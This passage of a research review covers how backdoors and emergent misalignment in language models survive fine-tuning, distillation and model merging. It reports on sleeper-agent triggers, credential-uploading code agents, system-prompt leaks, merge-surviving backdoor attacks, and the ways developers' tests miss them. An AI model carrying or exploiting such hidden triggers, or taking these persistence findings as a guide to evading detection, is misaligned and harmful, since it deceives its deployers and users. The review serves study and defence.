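Luong and Chen argue that the problem with adapters is mainly the small size of their updates, and only secondarily their low rank. They consider a simplified classifier with weights $W + s\Delta W$, where $\Delta W$ is the adapter's change and $s$ is a scaling factor. If the adapter favours the right answer more than it responds to the trigger, the right answer wins on triggered inputs once $s$ exceeds

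$$s^{*} = \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{eff}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ measures how strongly the original weights pull a triggered input towards the wrong answer, and $\rho_{\text{eff}}$ measures the adapter's net pull towards the right one. The terms $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\sigma_{\Delta}$ are the largest singular values of $W$ and $\Delta W$, the most that each matrix can stretch an input. In the tested models, $\sigma_{\Delta}$ was far smaller than $\sigma_{\text{pre}}$, so ordinary adapters rarely reached the threshold. As a finished adapter was scaled up, attack success stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, but very large scaling also harmed accuracy on clean inputs.

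This helps explain why adapters could remove several of the Llama sleepers in the replication, where the team used unusually high learning rates. The table below gives the main results. Where two rates appear together, the second is the rate after the second stage of training.

| Model | Trigger and behaviour | Later training | Attack success before | Attack success after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
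| Llama-3.3-70B, three versions | Deployment tag; hostile message | Adapter, ordinary chat | 100% | Mostly removed in one, not removed in two | *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* |
| Llama-3.3-70B, three versions | Same | Adapter, pirate chat | 100% | Removed in all three | Same |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with hidden reasoning | Same | Adapter, ordinary or pirate chat | 100% | Not removed by ordinary chat, mostly removed by pirate chat | Same |
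| Llama-3.1-8B, no hidden reasoning | Same | Adapter or full fine-tuning, ordinary or pirate chat | 100% | Not removed | Same |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Code comment; uploads credentials | 3,000 updates on coding tasks, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning | 100% | 8%, then 7% | Zhan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Same | Same | 100% | 20%, then 20% | Same |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Same | Same | 100% | 7%, then 8% | Same |
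| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rare tokens; refusal | Full fine-tuning on film reviews, then code and mathematics | 46% | 0%, then 0% | Cui and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Same | Same | 87% | 4%, then 2% | Same |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Backdoor planted by weight editing | Same | 49% | 53%, then 55% | Same |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Trigger designed to persist; refusal | Same | 100% | 100%, then 100% | Same |
| LLaMA, film reviews | The letters "mn"; wrong label | Clean reviews | Over 95% | 34% with full fine-tuning, 100% with an adapter | Luong and Chen |
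| LLaMA, grammar | Same | Clean sentences | Over 95% | 100% with either method | Same |

### What a hobbyist's fine-tune would probably do

Hobbyists usually train an adapter briefly on conversations, a fictional character or a specialist subject. None of these experiments reproduces such a run exactly. Luong and Chen did train adapters, but for classifiers, which only have to choose a label. Zhan and colleagues trained their agents for 3,000 updates on the same kind of work in which the trigger appears, which probably weakened the backdoor more than a short run on role-play would have.

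The replication comes closest to what a hobbyist would do, because it used adapters and everyday chat, and because pirate training is in effect a role-play fine-tune. At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps. At the batch size the team lists, that is about 2,500 short conversations, which a hobbyist could easily collect. At a rate of 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps. The team chose higher rates than are normal for models of this size because these worked better against the backdoor, but their models lost a fair amount of ability as a result. A hobbyist using ordinary settings would probably do less damage to the model's abilities but also leave more of the backdoor in place.

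A strongly trained trigger will probably survive a typical hobbyist's adapter, but a weakly trained one may well not. The replication team found that training the backdoor for longer generally made it more persistent, and one of the three outside models that they cleaned easily was itself only an adapter. But a hobbyist cannot tell from a model's size or origin how strongly its trigger was trained. The most persistent of the Llama sleepers has 8 billion parameters, a convenient size for home use, and its makers have published it on Hugging Face under a name that includes "sleeper-agent".

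Pirate training suppresses the backdoor only temporarily, which matters when several people modify a model in turn. If one person trains a sleeper model to talk like a pirate and a second person trains it to speak normally again, the second person could restore the backdoor without knowing it had ever existed.

### Why the developer would not notice

Developers usually judge a fine-tuned model by its loss on held-out examples and its score on the task they care about. A surviving backdoor affects neither measure if the test data doesn't contain the trigger. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and it makes the model reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer gives it. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, compared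 with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base. A user could also accidentally set off this trigger by writing a message of the right length.

The agents that Zhan and colleagues trained never uploaded credentials on the 100 test inputs without the trigger. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter agent improved from solving 6.7% of benchmark tasks to 9.0%, while the backdoor remained as strong as before. Planting the backdoor in their largest model had cut the number of tasks it solved from 101 out of 300 to 20. A developer who compared that model with the official release would have seen that something was wrong, but could not have told from the score that the cause was a backdoor.

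Even a tester who knew the trigger could miss a backdoor that partly survived fine-tuning. If the backdoor works on 8% of triggered inputs, ten independent tests will all look normal about 43% of the time. The result also depends on where the tester puts the trigger. In the 7-billion-parameter agent, the trigger comment worked 20% of the time when Zhan and colleagues placed it at a random point in a task, but only 2% of the time when they placed it at the first opportunity.

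## Whether fine-tuning or distillation passes on broad misalignment

Models with emergent misalignment have no trigger, so their bad behaviour appears in ordinary use and further training can act on it directly. In most experiments, training on a few hundred to a few thousand harmless examples removed nearly all of the bad behaviour from answers to everyday questions, though some remained in situations that resembled the original training. Distillation is harder to guard against because a student can become misaligned by training on a misaligned teacher's answers even after a filter has removed the harmful ones.

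### How narrow training makes a model broadly misaligned

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025. They adapted 6,000 requests for Python code from the *Sleeper Agents* data, paired them with answers that contained security holes, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the result (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026), although the training data contained nothing of the kind. Training on secure answers to the same requests did not have this effect, nor did training on the insecure answers when the user had requested them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggested that insecure code implies a malicious author when nobody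 asked for it, but not when it is part of a lesson.

Most later studies score answers in the same way. Researchers ask the model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world, and sample many answers to each. Another language model, the judge, grades every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, $a_i$, and for coherence, $c_i$. Over $N$ answers, the misalignment rate is

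$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[a_i<30\ \text{and}\ c_i>50\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if both conditions hold and as 0 otherwise. The coherence condition keeps gibberish from counting as malice. The cut-offs are arbitrary, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the rate shifted substantially when researchers rescored the same answers with another judge or threshold. Rates from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

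Turner, Soligo and colleagues wanted research models that were smaller, more misaligned and more coherent. Their best-known training sets contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, all written by other language models. Wang and colleagues report that training on such data worked in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and that a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time.

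Turner, Soligo and colleagues also produced the effect with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix, the same form of change as the PoisonGPT edit. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, such an adapter holds 8,192 numbers and takes up about 16 kilobytes. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reused the design in *An Emergent Mirage* and multiplied the adapter's output by 256, so the change to the model is larger than you would expect from the file size.

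### A broad organism and its narrow twin

Whether the misalignment spreads beyond the training subject depends on how the organism's maker trains it. The Hugging Face user cds-jb published two adapters for Qwen3-14B, described in *em-bad_medical-broad* and *em-bad_medical-narrow*. Both come from one pass over the same 7,049 examples of bad medical advice, with the same settings. For the narrow twin, cds-jb added a penalty to the loss:

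$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{narrow}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the base model's on ordinary, well-behaved answers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty lets the model change in medicine but keeps it close to the base model elsewhere.

| Model | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned on medical questions |
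|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unmodified | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Broad organism | 23.8% | 43.5% |
| Narrow organism | 3.8% | 32.2% |

Each rate comes from 400 answers, so 3.8% is about 15 of them. In one answer to a health question, the broad organism recommended belladonna, a poisonous plant, for aches and pains.

The narrowly misaligned model is more worrying than the broadly misaligned one if it is found without its label, because general questions are less likely to expose it. If someone asked each model ten general questions and the answers were independent, the broad model would give no misaligned answers about 7% of the time, and the narrow model about 68% of the time. Yet nearly a third of the narrow model's answers to health questions are misaligned. Both model cards include a plain warning against deployment.

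### Why ordinary data reach the misbehaviour

Unlike a backdoored model, a broadly misaligned one gives bad answers to the very kind of prompt that fills an ordinary training set. A toy model shows what follows from this. Suppose the model answers prompt $x$ as a blend of a good character and a bad one:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x) = (1-m)\,p_{\text{good}}(y\mid x) + m\,p_{\text{bad}}(y\mid x)$$

where $m$ is the share of the bad character. The loss on one training example is $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, and it changes with $m$ at the rate

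$$\frac{\partial}{\partial m}\bigl(-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(y\mid x)-p_{\text{bad}}(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

If the good character is more likely to have written the answer $y$, this rate is positive, so training reduces $m$. If $m$ is the same for all prompts, training on a polite answer about gardening also makes the model's medical advice safer.

The toy model also predicts where repair should fail. Training on an answer that both characters would give, such as the solution to a sum, hardly changes $m$. If $m$ is higher in some contexts than in others, training on chat may lower it for chat but leave it high for code.

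Real models are more complicated, but Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found something similar inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity made normal GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They think a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the ones who would give it. But they list ten features that control the misalignment, and several concern sarcasm, so attributing it to a single bad character is an oversimplification.

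### Repair with a few hundred examples

Wang and colleagues also tried to reverse the misalignment. They took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, the misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. (They give the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, but 35 times four is 140.) Fine-tuning instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the score to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

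Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this more systematically on open-weight models. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) and wrote good and bad answers for each of the twelve combinations. Models trained on bad answers in one combination also became misaligned in others, and the effect was stronger in combinations that shared the task than in those that shared only the subject. But when misaligned models were then trained on good answers, most combinations reduced misalignment to nearly zero, whichever task had caused it.

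If a model organism leaks by accident, someone who fine-tunes it on well-written chat for reasons unrelated to safety will probably repair most of its general misbehaviour without knowing it. The researchers in these experiments were trying to repair their models, but they used ordinary correct answers, which a hobbyist would normally use too.

However, the fine-tuning data must distinguish good behaviour from bad. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models that acquired different levels of misalignment from their original training text. Fine-tuning them on multiple-choice questions and Python exercises barely changed their misalignment. These models were not emergently misaligned, so the comparison is loose. The result still fits the toy model, because a malicious character and a kind one may well pick the same answer on a multiple-choice test. A hobbyist who fine-tunes only for exam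 scores may repair less of the misalignment than one who trains on everyday advice.

### Relapse and incomplete repair

Some of the apparent speed of repair may come from the style of the data. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first the results looked even better than OpenAI's, because 40 safe examples realigned the model and the second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice.

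The paper shows that 40 examples is too optimistic an estimate of what repair requires and that a repaired model has no lasting immunity, but it doesn't show that repair fails. It also raises a doubt about the other experiments, since few of them control for answer length. A model that has learned to write long, careful-sounding answers may score better with a judge before its advice has improved much.

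Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found that retraining repaired models much less completely. They misaligned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then trained each model on correct answers to the same questions. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (overtly harmful), the unmodified models averaged 0.07. The trivia models rose to 0.71 and fell back only to 0.43, and the code models rose to 0.39 and fell back to 0.24. The largest model recovered best, with its trivia version falling from 0.80 to 0.18. The smallest did not recover from insecure code at all.

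Much of the gap between these results and OpenAI's probably comes from the scoring. Vaugrante and colleagues used 320 prompts designed to provoke abuse, stereotypes or harmful advice, drew ten answers to each and counted only the worst. A model that gives a harmful answer 5% of the time will give at least one harmful answer in ten tries about 40% of the time. So their score is closer to what a hostile or very persistent user would find, while OpenAI's is closer to what an ordinary user would see in a single conversation. The repaired models' ratings of their own harmfulness were also unreliable. After repair, the trivia models rated themselves at 0.14 on average, a third of what the researchers measured.

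Dubiński and colleagues looked for misalignment that depends on context. They misaligned GPT-4o by training it on insecure code, then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After all 10,000, the model looked almost perfectly normal on the standard questions. But when the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the unmodified GPT-4o. Most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

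Clean training had therefore left something like a weak backdoor, triggered by anything that resembles the original training data. Nobody designed this trigger, but it isn't rare, since software that calls a language model often asks for answers in a code-like format. Still, 0.41% is a low rate, and a company could run such a model for a long time without harm.

Mixing the harmful and harmless examples in one training set gives a much worse result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% insecure code. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction. The mixture contained proportionally more harmless data than the two-stage training did, so the order of training seems to matter a great deal. Fine-tuning an organism on clean data repairs it fairly well, but mixing the organism's training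 data into a larger clean set may only hide the misalignment.

The narrow fault may also outlast the broad misalignment. In OpenAI's experiment, the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the model repaired with secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to normal after 180 steps. By analogy, fine-tuning a bad-medical-advice organism on cookery questions might produce a pleasant assistant that still gives dangerous advice about medicines. The narrow Qwen3-14B organism would be an obvious choice for testing this, because it already behaves almost normally on everything else.

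### When the recipe fails

Everything so far assumes that an organism is misaligned to begin with. Betley and colleagues published a misaligned model made from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The research group EleutherAI later fine-tuned the same base model on insecure code and published the result as Qwen-Coder-Insecure. EleutherAI writes on the model card that its version does not give misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' test questions, "for reasons we don't currently understand".

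Others have had mixed results with this base model. xplorer1's blog post *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* describes using the original training settings with a quantized base and getting a model that wrote only code, whatever the question. The scoring may hide misalignment in such a model, because graders don't usually count code as a misaligned answer. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports using the original program and finding no emergent misalignment from "evil numbers", another of the original datasets, which consists of number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666. A possible explanation is that the original "evil numbers" models were misaligned only in certain contexts, as Dubiński and colleagues point out.

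Training length could also explain some of the differences. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment appears late in training, after a model has learned most of the task, and that stopping early usually avoids it. Two groups following nearly the same recipe could therefore get different results if one stopped before misalignment began and the other stopped after. No one appears to have checked whether this happened to EleutherAI.

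A model's name or training recipe is poor evidence of how it behaves. A company that searched its systems for models with "insecure" in their ancestry would find EleutherAI's model, which seems to be harmless in conversation. But that model was trained on code with security holes, and the test questions don't measure whether it writes such code for users. They also don't include the Python instruction that exposed GPT-4o's misalignment. A derivative of an organism that really is misaligned may also have lost the misalignment in a later fine-tune. A deployer can use ancestry to decide what to test for, but needs to run the tests to find out whether the model is misaligned.

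### Subliminal learning

Distillation can pass on misalignment without passing on any weights. A student trained on an organism's reckless advice gets the same kind of training that the organism had, and this works whatever base model the student starts from. A filter can remove such advice, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a second route, subliminal learning, which filters do not prevent.

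Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment on subliminal learning, in which researchers instruct a model to love owls and have it continue sequences of numbers. They filter out any reference to owls, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers, without the instruction. This student model tends to choose owls when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment passes to a student in the same way, through a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) adds seven tasks on which subliminal learning occurs, and stresses that the main danger is a trait nobody thought to test for.

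In the original experiments, the effect depended on teacher and student sharing a base model. A simplified version of the theory shows why. Let the base model have weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0+\delta$, where $\delta$ is small. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the base model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about $J\delta$. A student that starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's changes its weights by $\Delta = \eta J^{T}J\delta$. Comparing this change with the teacher's gives

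$$\delta^{T}\Delta = \eta\,\delta^{T}J^{T}J\delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^{2} \ge 0$$

So the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst neither towards nor away from it, whatever the prompts are about. The change that made the teacher favour owls in its answers also slightly altered how it continues number sequences, and the student picks up part of that change when it is trained to copy those sequences. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

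Blank and colleagues report that instructing a model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in roughly one direction, and that training a student on the teacher's numbers produces a similar shift in the student. When the researchers replaced the student's activity along that direction with the original model's, more than half of the new preference disappeared.

Transfer is much stronger when teacher and student share a base model, but it can occur without one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many 160-million-parameter students on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any comparable control, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting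 weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points, though rare cases reached 61 points. The models were small and the preferences harmless, but the results show that a different base is not complete protection. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural text, which can carry more than numbers can.

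### What a misaligned teacher's answers do

Askin and colleagues provide the most useful numbers on misalignment itself. They made several teachers by training Llama-3.1-8B on bad answers about medicine or sport, then trained fresh copies of the same model as students. One set of students used 1,200 harmless prompts on a wide range of subjects, and another used 7,500 mathematics problems. For the first set, they used another model to remove any teacher answer that looked misaligned, under stricter thresholds than they used in testing. The teachers gave misaligned answers to 83.3% of test questions on average, compared with 6.7% for the unmodified model.

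| How the student learned | Misaligned after general prompts | Misaligned after mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| From the teacher's written answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| From the teacher's scores for the student's own answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| From the teacher's full word probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The first row matters most for leakage because a published dataset normally contains only written answers, and the other methods need access to the teacher itself. A filter can miss bad advice that sounds reasonable, so part of the 57.6% may come from ordinary harmful examples that got through. Mathematics answers are unlikely to contain such advice, but students trained on them were still nearly four times as likely as the unmodified model to give a misaligned answer.

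For someone who downloads a dataset that an organism wrote, the risk therefore depends heavily on which model they train. Removing the harmful answers should remove most of the danger if that model comes from another family, but it is not enough if the model is a copy of the organism's base. This match could easily happen by chance, because researchers often build organisms on the same popular Qwen and Llama models that hobbyists use. For example, someone who has unknowingly installed a derivative of an organism might have it write a few thousand practice dialogues and then use them to fine-tune the official release. An attacker could also arrange the match on purpose and publish a dataset that looks clean to every reader.

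Misalignment also seems to pass less completely than good behaviour. In these experiments, the students of misaligned teachers gave misaligned answers less often than their teachers did. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, all three methods brought the students back close to the unmodified model. The team suggests that the developers' extensive safety training of these models may explain the difference. If so, a student distilled from an organism would usually lose much of the misalignment it had picked up after further training on a well-behaved model's answers. However, none of these tests used the Python instruction that exposed misalignment in GPT-4o.

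## What merging does to an inherited behaviour

Merging usually involves no training, so unlike fine-tuning, it gives the model no good answers to learn in place of the organism's bad ones. How much of the behaviour remains depends on how much of the organism's task vector goes into the merge and on what the other parents add. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) found that an even mix with a harmless adapter removed about 99% of an organism's broad misalignment, while an even mix with a second organism preserved more than 90% of it. Earlier studies had seemed to contradict each other, with some finding that merging spreads bad behaviour and others finding that it removes it.

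### The arithmetic of the common methods

Linear averaging gives each parent a share $w_i$, and the shares add up to one. An average of the parents' weights is then the same as the base model plus an average of their task vectors:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \sum_i w_i\theta_i = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i w_i\tau_i$$

Task arithmetic is the general merge formula from the first section, with scaling factors that need not add up to one. Often a single factor, $\lambda$, applies to all parents. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.3 as the usual value of $\lambda$, regardless of the number of parents.

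SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) combines two models along an arc instead of a straight line:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \frac{\sin((1-t)\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_1 + \frac{\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_2$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 to 1, and $\Omega$ is the angle between the two sets of weights. Two fine-tunes of the same base usually differ so little that $\Omega$ is tiny, so SLERP gives almost the same result as an ordinary average.

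TIES tries to stop task vectors from cancelling each other out. It first sets the smallest entries of each task vector to zero. For each weight $j$, it then adds up the parents' entries to see whether the total is positive or negative, and averages only the entries with that sign:

$$\tau_{\text{merge},j} = \frac{1}{|A_j|}\sum_{i\in A_j}\tau_{i,j}$$

where $A_j$ is the set of parents whose entry has the winning sign. A factor $\lambda$ scales the result before it goes onto the base.

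DARE sets entries of each task vector to zero at random, with probability $p$, and divides the remaining ones by $1-p$ so that each entry keeps its value on average. A weighted sum or TIES then combines the thinned task vectors.

### A worked merge

Suppose a model has only three weights. The table shows the task vectors of an organism and three clean fine-tunes, followed by the average of the organism and clean model A, and then the average of all four.

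| | Organism | Clean A | Clean B | Clean C | Organism and A | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Weight 2 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Weight 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The organism contributes half of its task vector, (0.4, −0.2, 0.1), to the first merge and a quarter, (0.2, −0.1, 0.05), to the second. The length falls from 0.92 for the full vector to 0.46 and then to 0.23.

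Merging affects each weight change differently. The change to weight 1 shrinks as the organism's share of the merge falls, because the clean models have little net effect on that weight. Clean model A alone reverses the sign of the change to weight 2. All four parents raise weight 3 by the same amount, so averaging never reduces the increase. If the bad behaviour depended only on weight 3, the merged model would inherit it in full.

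Other methods give the organism a different share. Task arithmetic with $\lambda = 0.3$ uses 30% of the organism's task vector in both merges, since adding clean models doesn't lower the factor. Before scaling, TIES without its trimming step produces (0.8, 0.6, 0.2) from the pair and (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) from all four, so the pair merge keeps the organism's full change of 0.8 to weight 1. DARE with $p = 0.5$ would turn that 0.8 into either 0 or 1.6.

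Researchers measure how much two task vectors overlap by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 0.042 for image models that had learned different tasks. *Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) reports values of 0.54 to 0.56 for image models that had learned the same task.

### Why behaviour need not shrink in proportion

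The weights change smoothly as the organism's share falls, but a model's choice of answer can switch abruptly. In a toy model, the probability of a bad answer depends on a score that rises in a straight line with the organism's share, $c$:

$$P(\text{bad}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bc)}}$$

Here $a$ is the base model's score, and $b$ is what the organism's full task vector adds to it. If a base model gives bad answers 1% of the time and an organism raises this to 40%, the formula gives about 8% at half strength and 3% at quarter strength. If a backdoor raises it to 99.99%, the trigger still works 91% of the time at half strength and 24% at quarter strength. So two backdoors that both seem to work every time could work at very different rates after a merge, because one may have a much larger $b$ than it needed.

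Experiments broadly support this. Zhang and colleagues gradually raised a backdoored image model's merging coefficient. As they did, the merged model's representations of images containing the trigger moved steadily towards the region that the model labels as the attacker's chosen class, but the label changes only when they cross the region's boundary. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) varied how long they trained a backdoored text classifier and its clean partner. When they trained the backdoored model for nine passes through its data and the clean one for three, the trigger still worked on 67.3% of inputs after merging, far more often than in the other combinations.

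The toy model leaves out the other parents' effect on the score. A clean parent may lower the score further, and a parent that shares the behaviour will bring it back up.

### The conflicting results of 2024

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) argued that one unsafe parent model can make the merged model unsafe. They combined general chat models, which refuse most harmful requests, with models specialised in science, medicine or mathematics, which refuse fewer. They sent 1,733 harmful requests to each model and had a safety classifier judge the answers. The table gives the share of safe answers for the parents and for merges made with TIES.

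| Parents | Each parent | Grid search | Automatic search for subject accuracy | Same search with safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | 91.5%, 64.8% | 72.7% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3, OpenBioLLM | 97.9%, 48.3% | 89.3% | 79.8% | 96.0% |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | 91.6%, 80.0%, 65.0% | 76.5% | 49.1% | 76.6% |

In the grid search, the team tried many merge settings and kept the one with the best accuracy in the specialist subject. These merges all scored between their best and worst parents, so "spoil" overstates the effect. The merges that scored below their worst parent came from automatic searches, which chose the merging weights using only examples from the specialist subjects. When the team added examples of refusals to the search, the TIES merges in the table did at least as well as those from the grid search.

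The study measured how well a merge keeps a good behaviour, not whether it inherits a planted one, because none of these parents was a model organism. The specialists were ordinary models with weaker refusals.

Arora and colleagues proposed merging as a remedy for planted behaviour. They trained BERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews and planted one of five backdoors that made it call any triggered review negative. They then averaged it with a clean model trained on other reviews, from IMDB, Yelp or Amazon. The third column gives the range across these three clean models.

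| Trigger | Before merging | With one clean model | With three clean models | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 78.0–99.5% | 13.1% | 8.6% |
| An inserted sentence | 100% | 23.9–99.4% | 5.1% | 3.8% |
| A sentence structure | 95.7% | 55.6–83.9% | 30.1% | 16.8% |
| Substituted synonyms | 97.9% | 68.8–89.9% | 36.9% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of one label | 81.5% | 52.2–64.3% | 42.9% | 41.4% |

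The last column is needed because a clean classifier also mislabels some triggered reviews, so the figures could not be expected to reach zero. At half strength, several backdoors remained dangerous, and merging with one partner barely weakened the rare-word trigger. At quarter strength, that trigger had little more effect than it had on a clean model. The toy model predicts this pattern for a strong backdoor.

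Arora and colleagues also merged the backdoored model with each of the 28 possible pairs of eight sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face, whose training they knew nothing about. Attack success fell substantially. This setup is closer to how hobbyists choose models to merge. However, most of the evidence comes from classifiers that all perform the same kind of task, which the team acknowledges as a limitation.

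Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ordinary backdoors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They merged one backdoored image model with five clean ones that had learned other tasks. Before merging, existing attacks worked 89% to 100% of the time. After merging, 37 of the 40 success rates in the main comparison were below 20%, and the other three, all from one attack, were 20.9%, 25.1% and 28.3%. The paper's introduction gives the limit as 20%, which is slightly too low, and a later passage gives it as 30%.

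However, they wrote the paper to show that an attacker can do better. They designed a backdoor to work across a wide range of merging coefficients, and it succeeded on more than 96% of triggered images under all five merging methods in that comparison.

### Backdoors in larger merges and language models

Pawlak and colleagues tested much heavier dilution in October 2025. They merged one backdoored image model with nine clean models for the same task, weighting all ten equally. An ordinary trigger then worked less than 0.3% of the time. The BadMerging attack still worked 27% of the time on one dataset and 84% on another. The team's strengthened version worked 97% and almost 100% of the time, respectively.

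They analysed the attacks by subtracting the weights of a clean fine-tune from those of a backdoored one for the same task. The difference, which they call a backdoor vector, separates the backdoor from what the model learned about its task. When they added larger and larger multiples of this vector to a clean model, the backdoor became much stronger while ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. As a defence, subtracting the vector of a simple, unrelated backdoor reduced the BadMerging attack's success rate from 27% to 17% on the first dataset and from 84% to 65% on the second, but hardly affected the strengthened version.

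The attacks that survived merging best used triggers that exploit weaknesses already present in the base model. These triggers worked even when every model in the merge was clean. A merged model can therefore show a high attack success rate without having inherited the planted behaviour, so such results may overstate how much of that behaviour passes through a merge.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, presented the first attack of this kind on language models. They report that the merged model inherits the backdoor from their malicious model but stays useful for its intended tasks, including when they used real-world models. They also report that the attack withstood three defences, including one that removes some of the model's weights and trains it further.

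Such attacks may be less reliable in chat models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models*, adapted Merge Hijacking to make chat models comply with harmful requests. After merging, the attack worked on at most 47% of triggered requests, and never in merges based on Qwen. But this was the baseline they wanted their own attack to beat, and they had partly masked the backdoor with further fine-tuning, which probably weakened it.

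### Merging published organisms

Zhou and Rodolà provide the evidence that bears most directly on accidental leakage, because they merged real organisms and had not prepared them to survive. They used four published adapters of the kind that Turner, Soligo and colleagues developed: a bad-medical-advice and a risky-financial-advice organism for each of two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. They combined each with a second adapter:

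$$\Delta W_{\text{merge}} = w\,\Delta W_{\text{organism}} + (1-w)\,\Delta W_{\text{partner}}$$

The main experiments first scaled the partner's changes to the same size as the organism's, so that $w$ measured the organism's real share. The table shows how much broad misalignment remained, where 100% is the unmerged organism's misalignment if the partner was harmless, or the weighted average of the two parents' misalignment if the partner was a second organism.

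| Organism's share, $w$ | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, harmless partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen, second organism | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Llama, harmless partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
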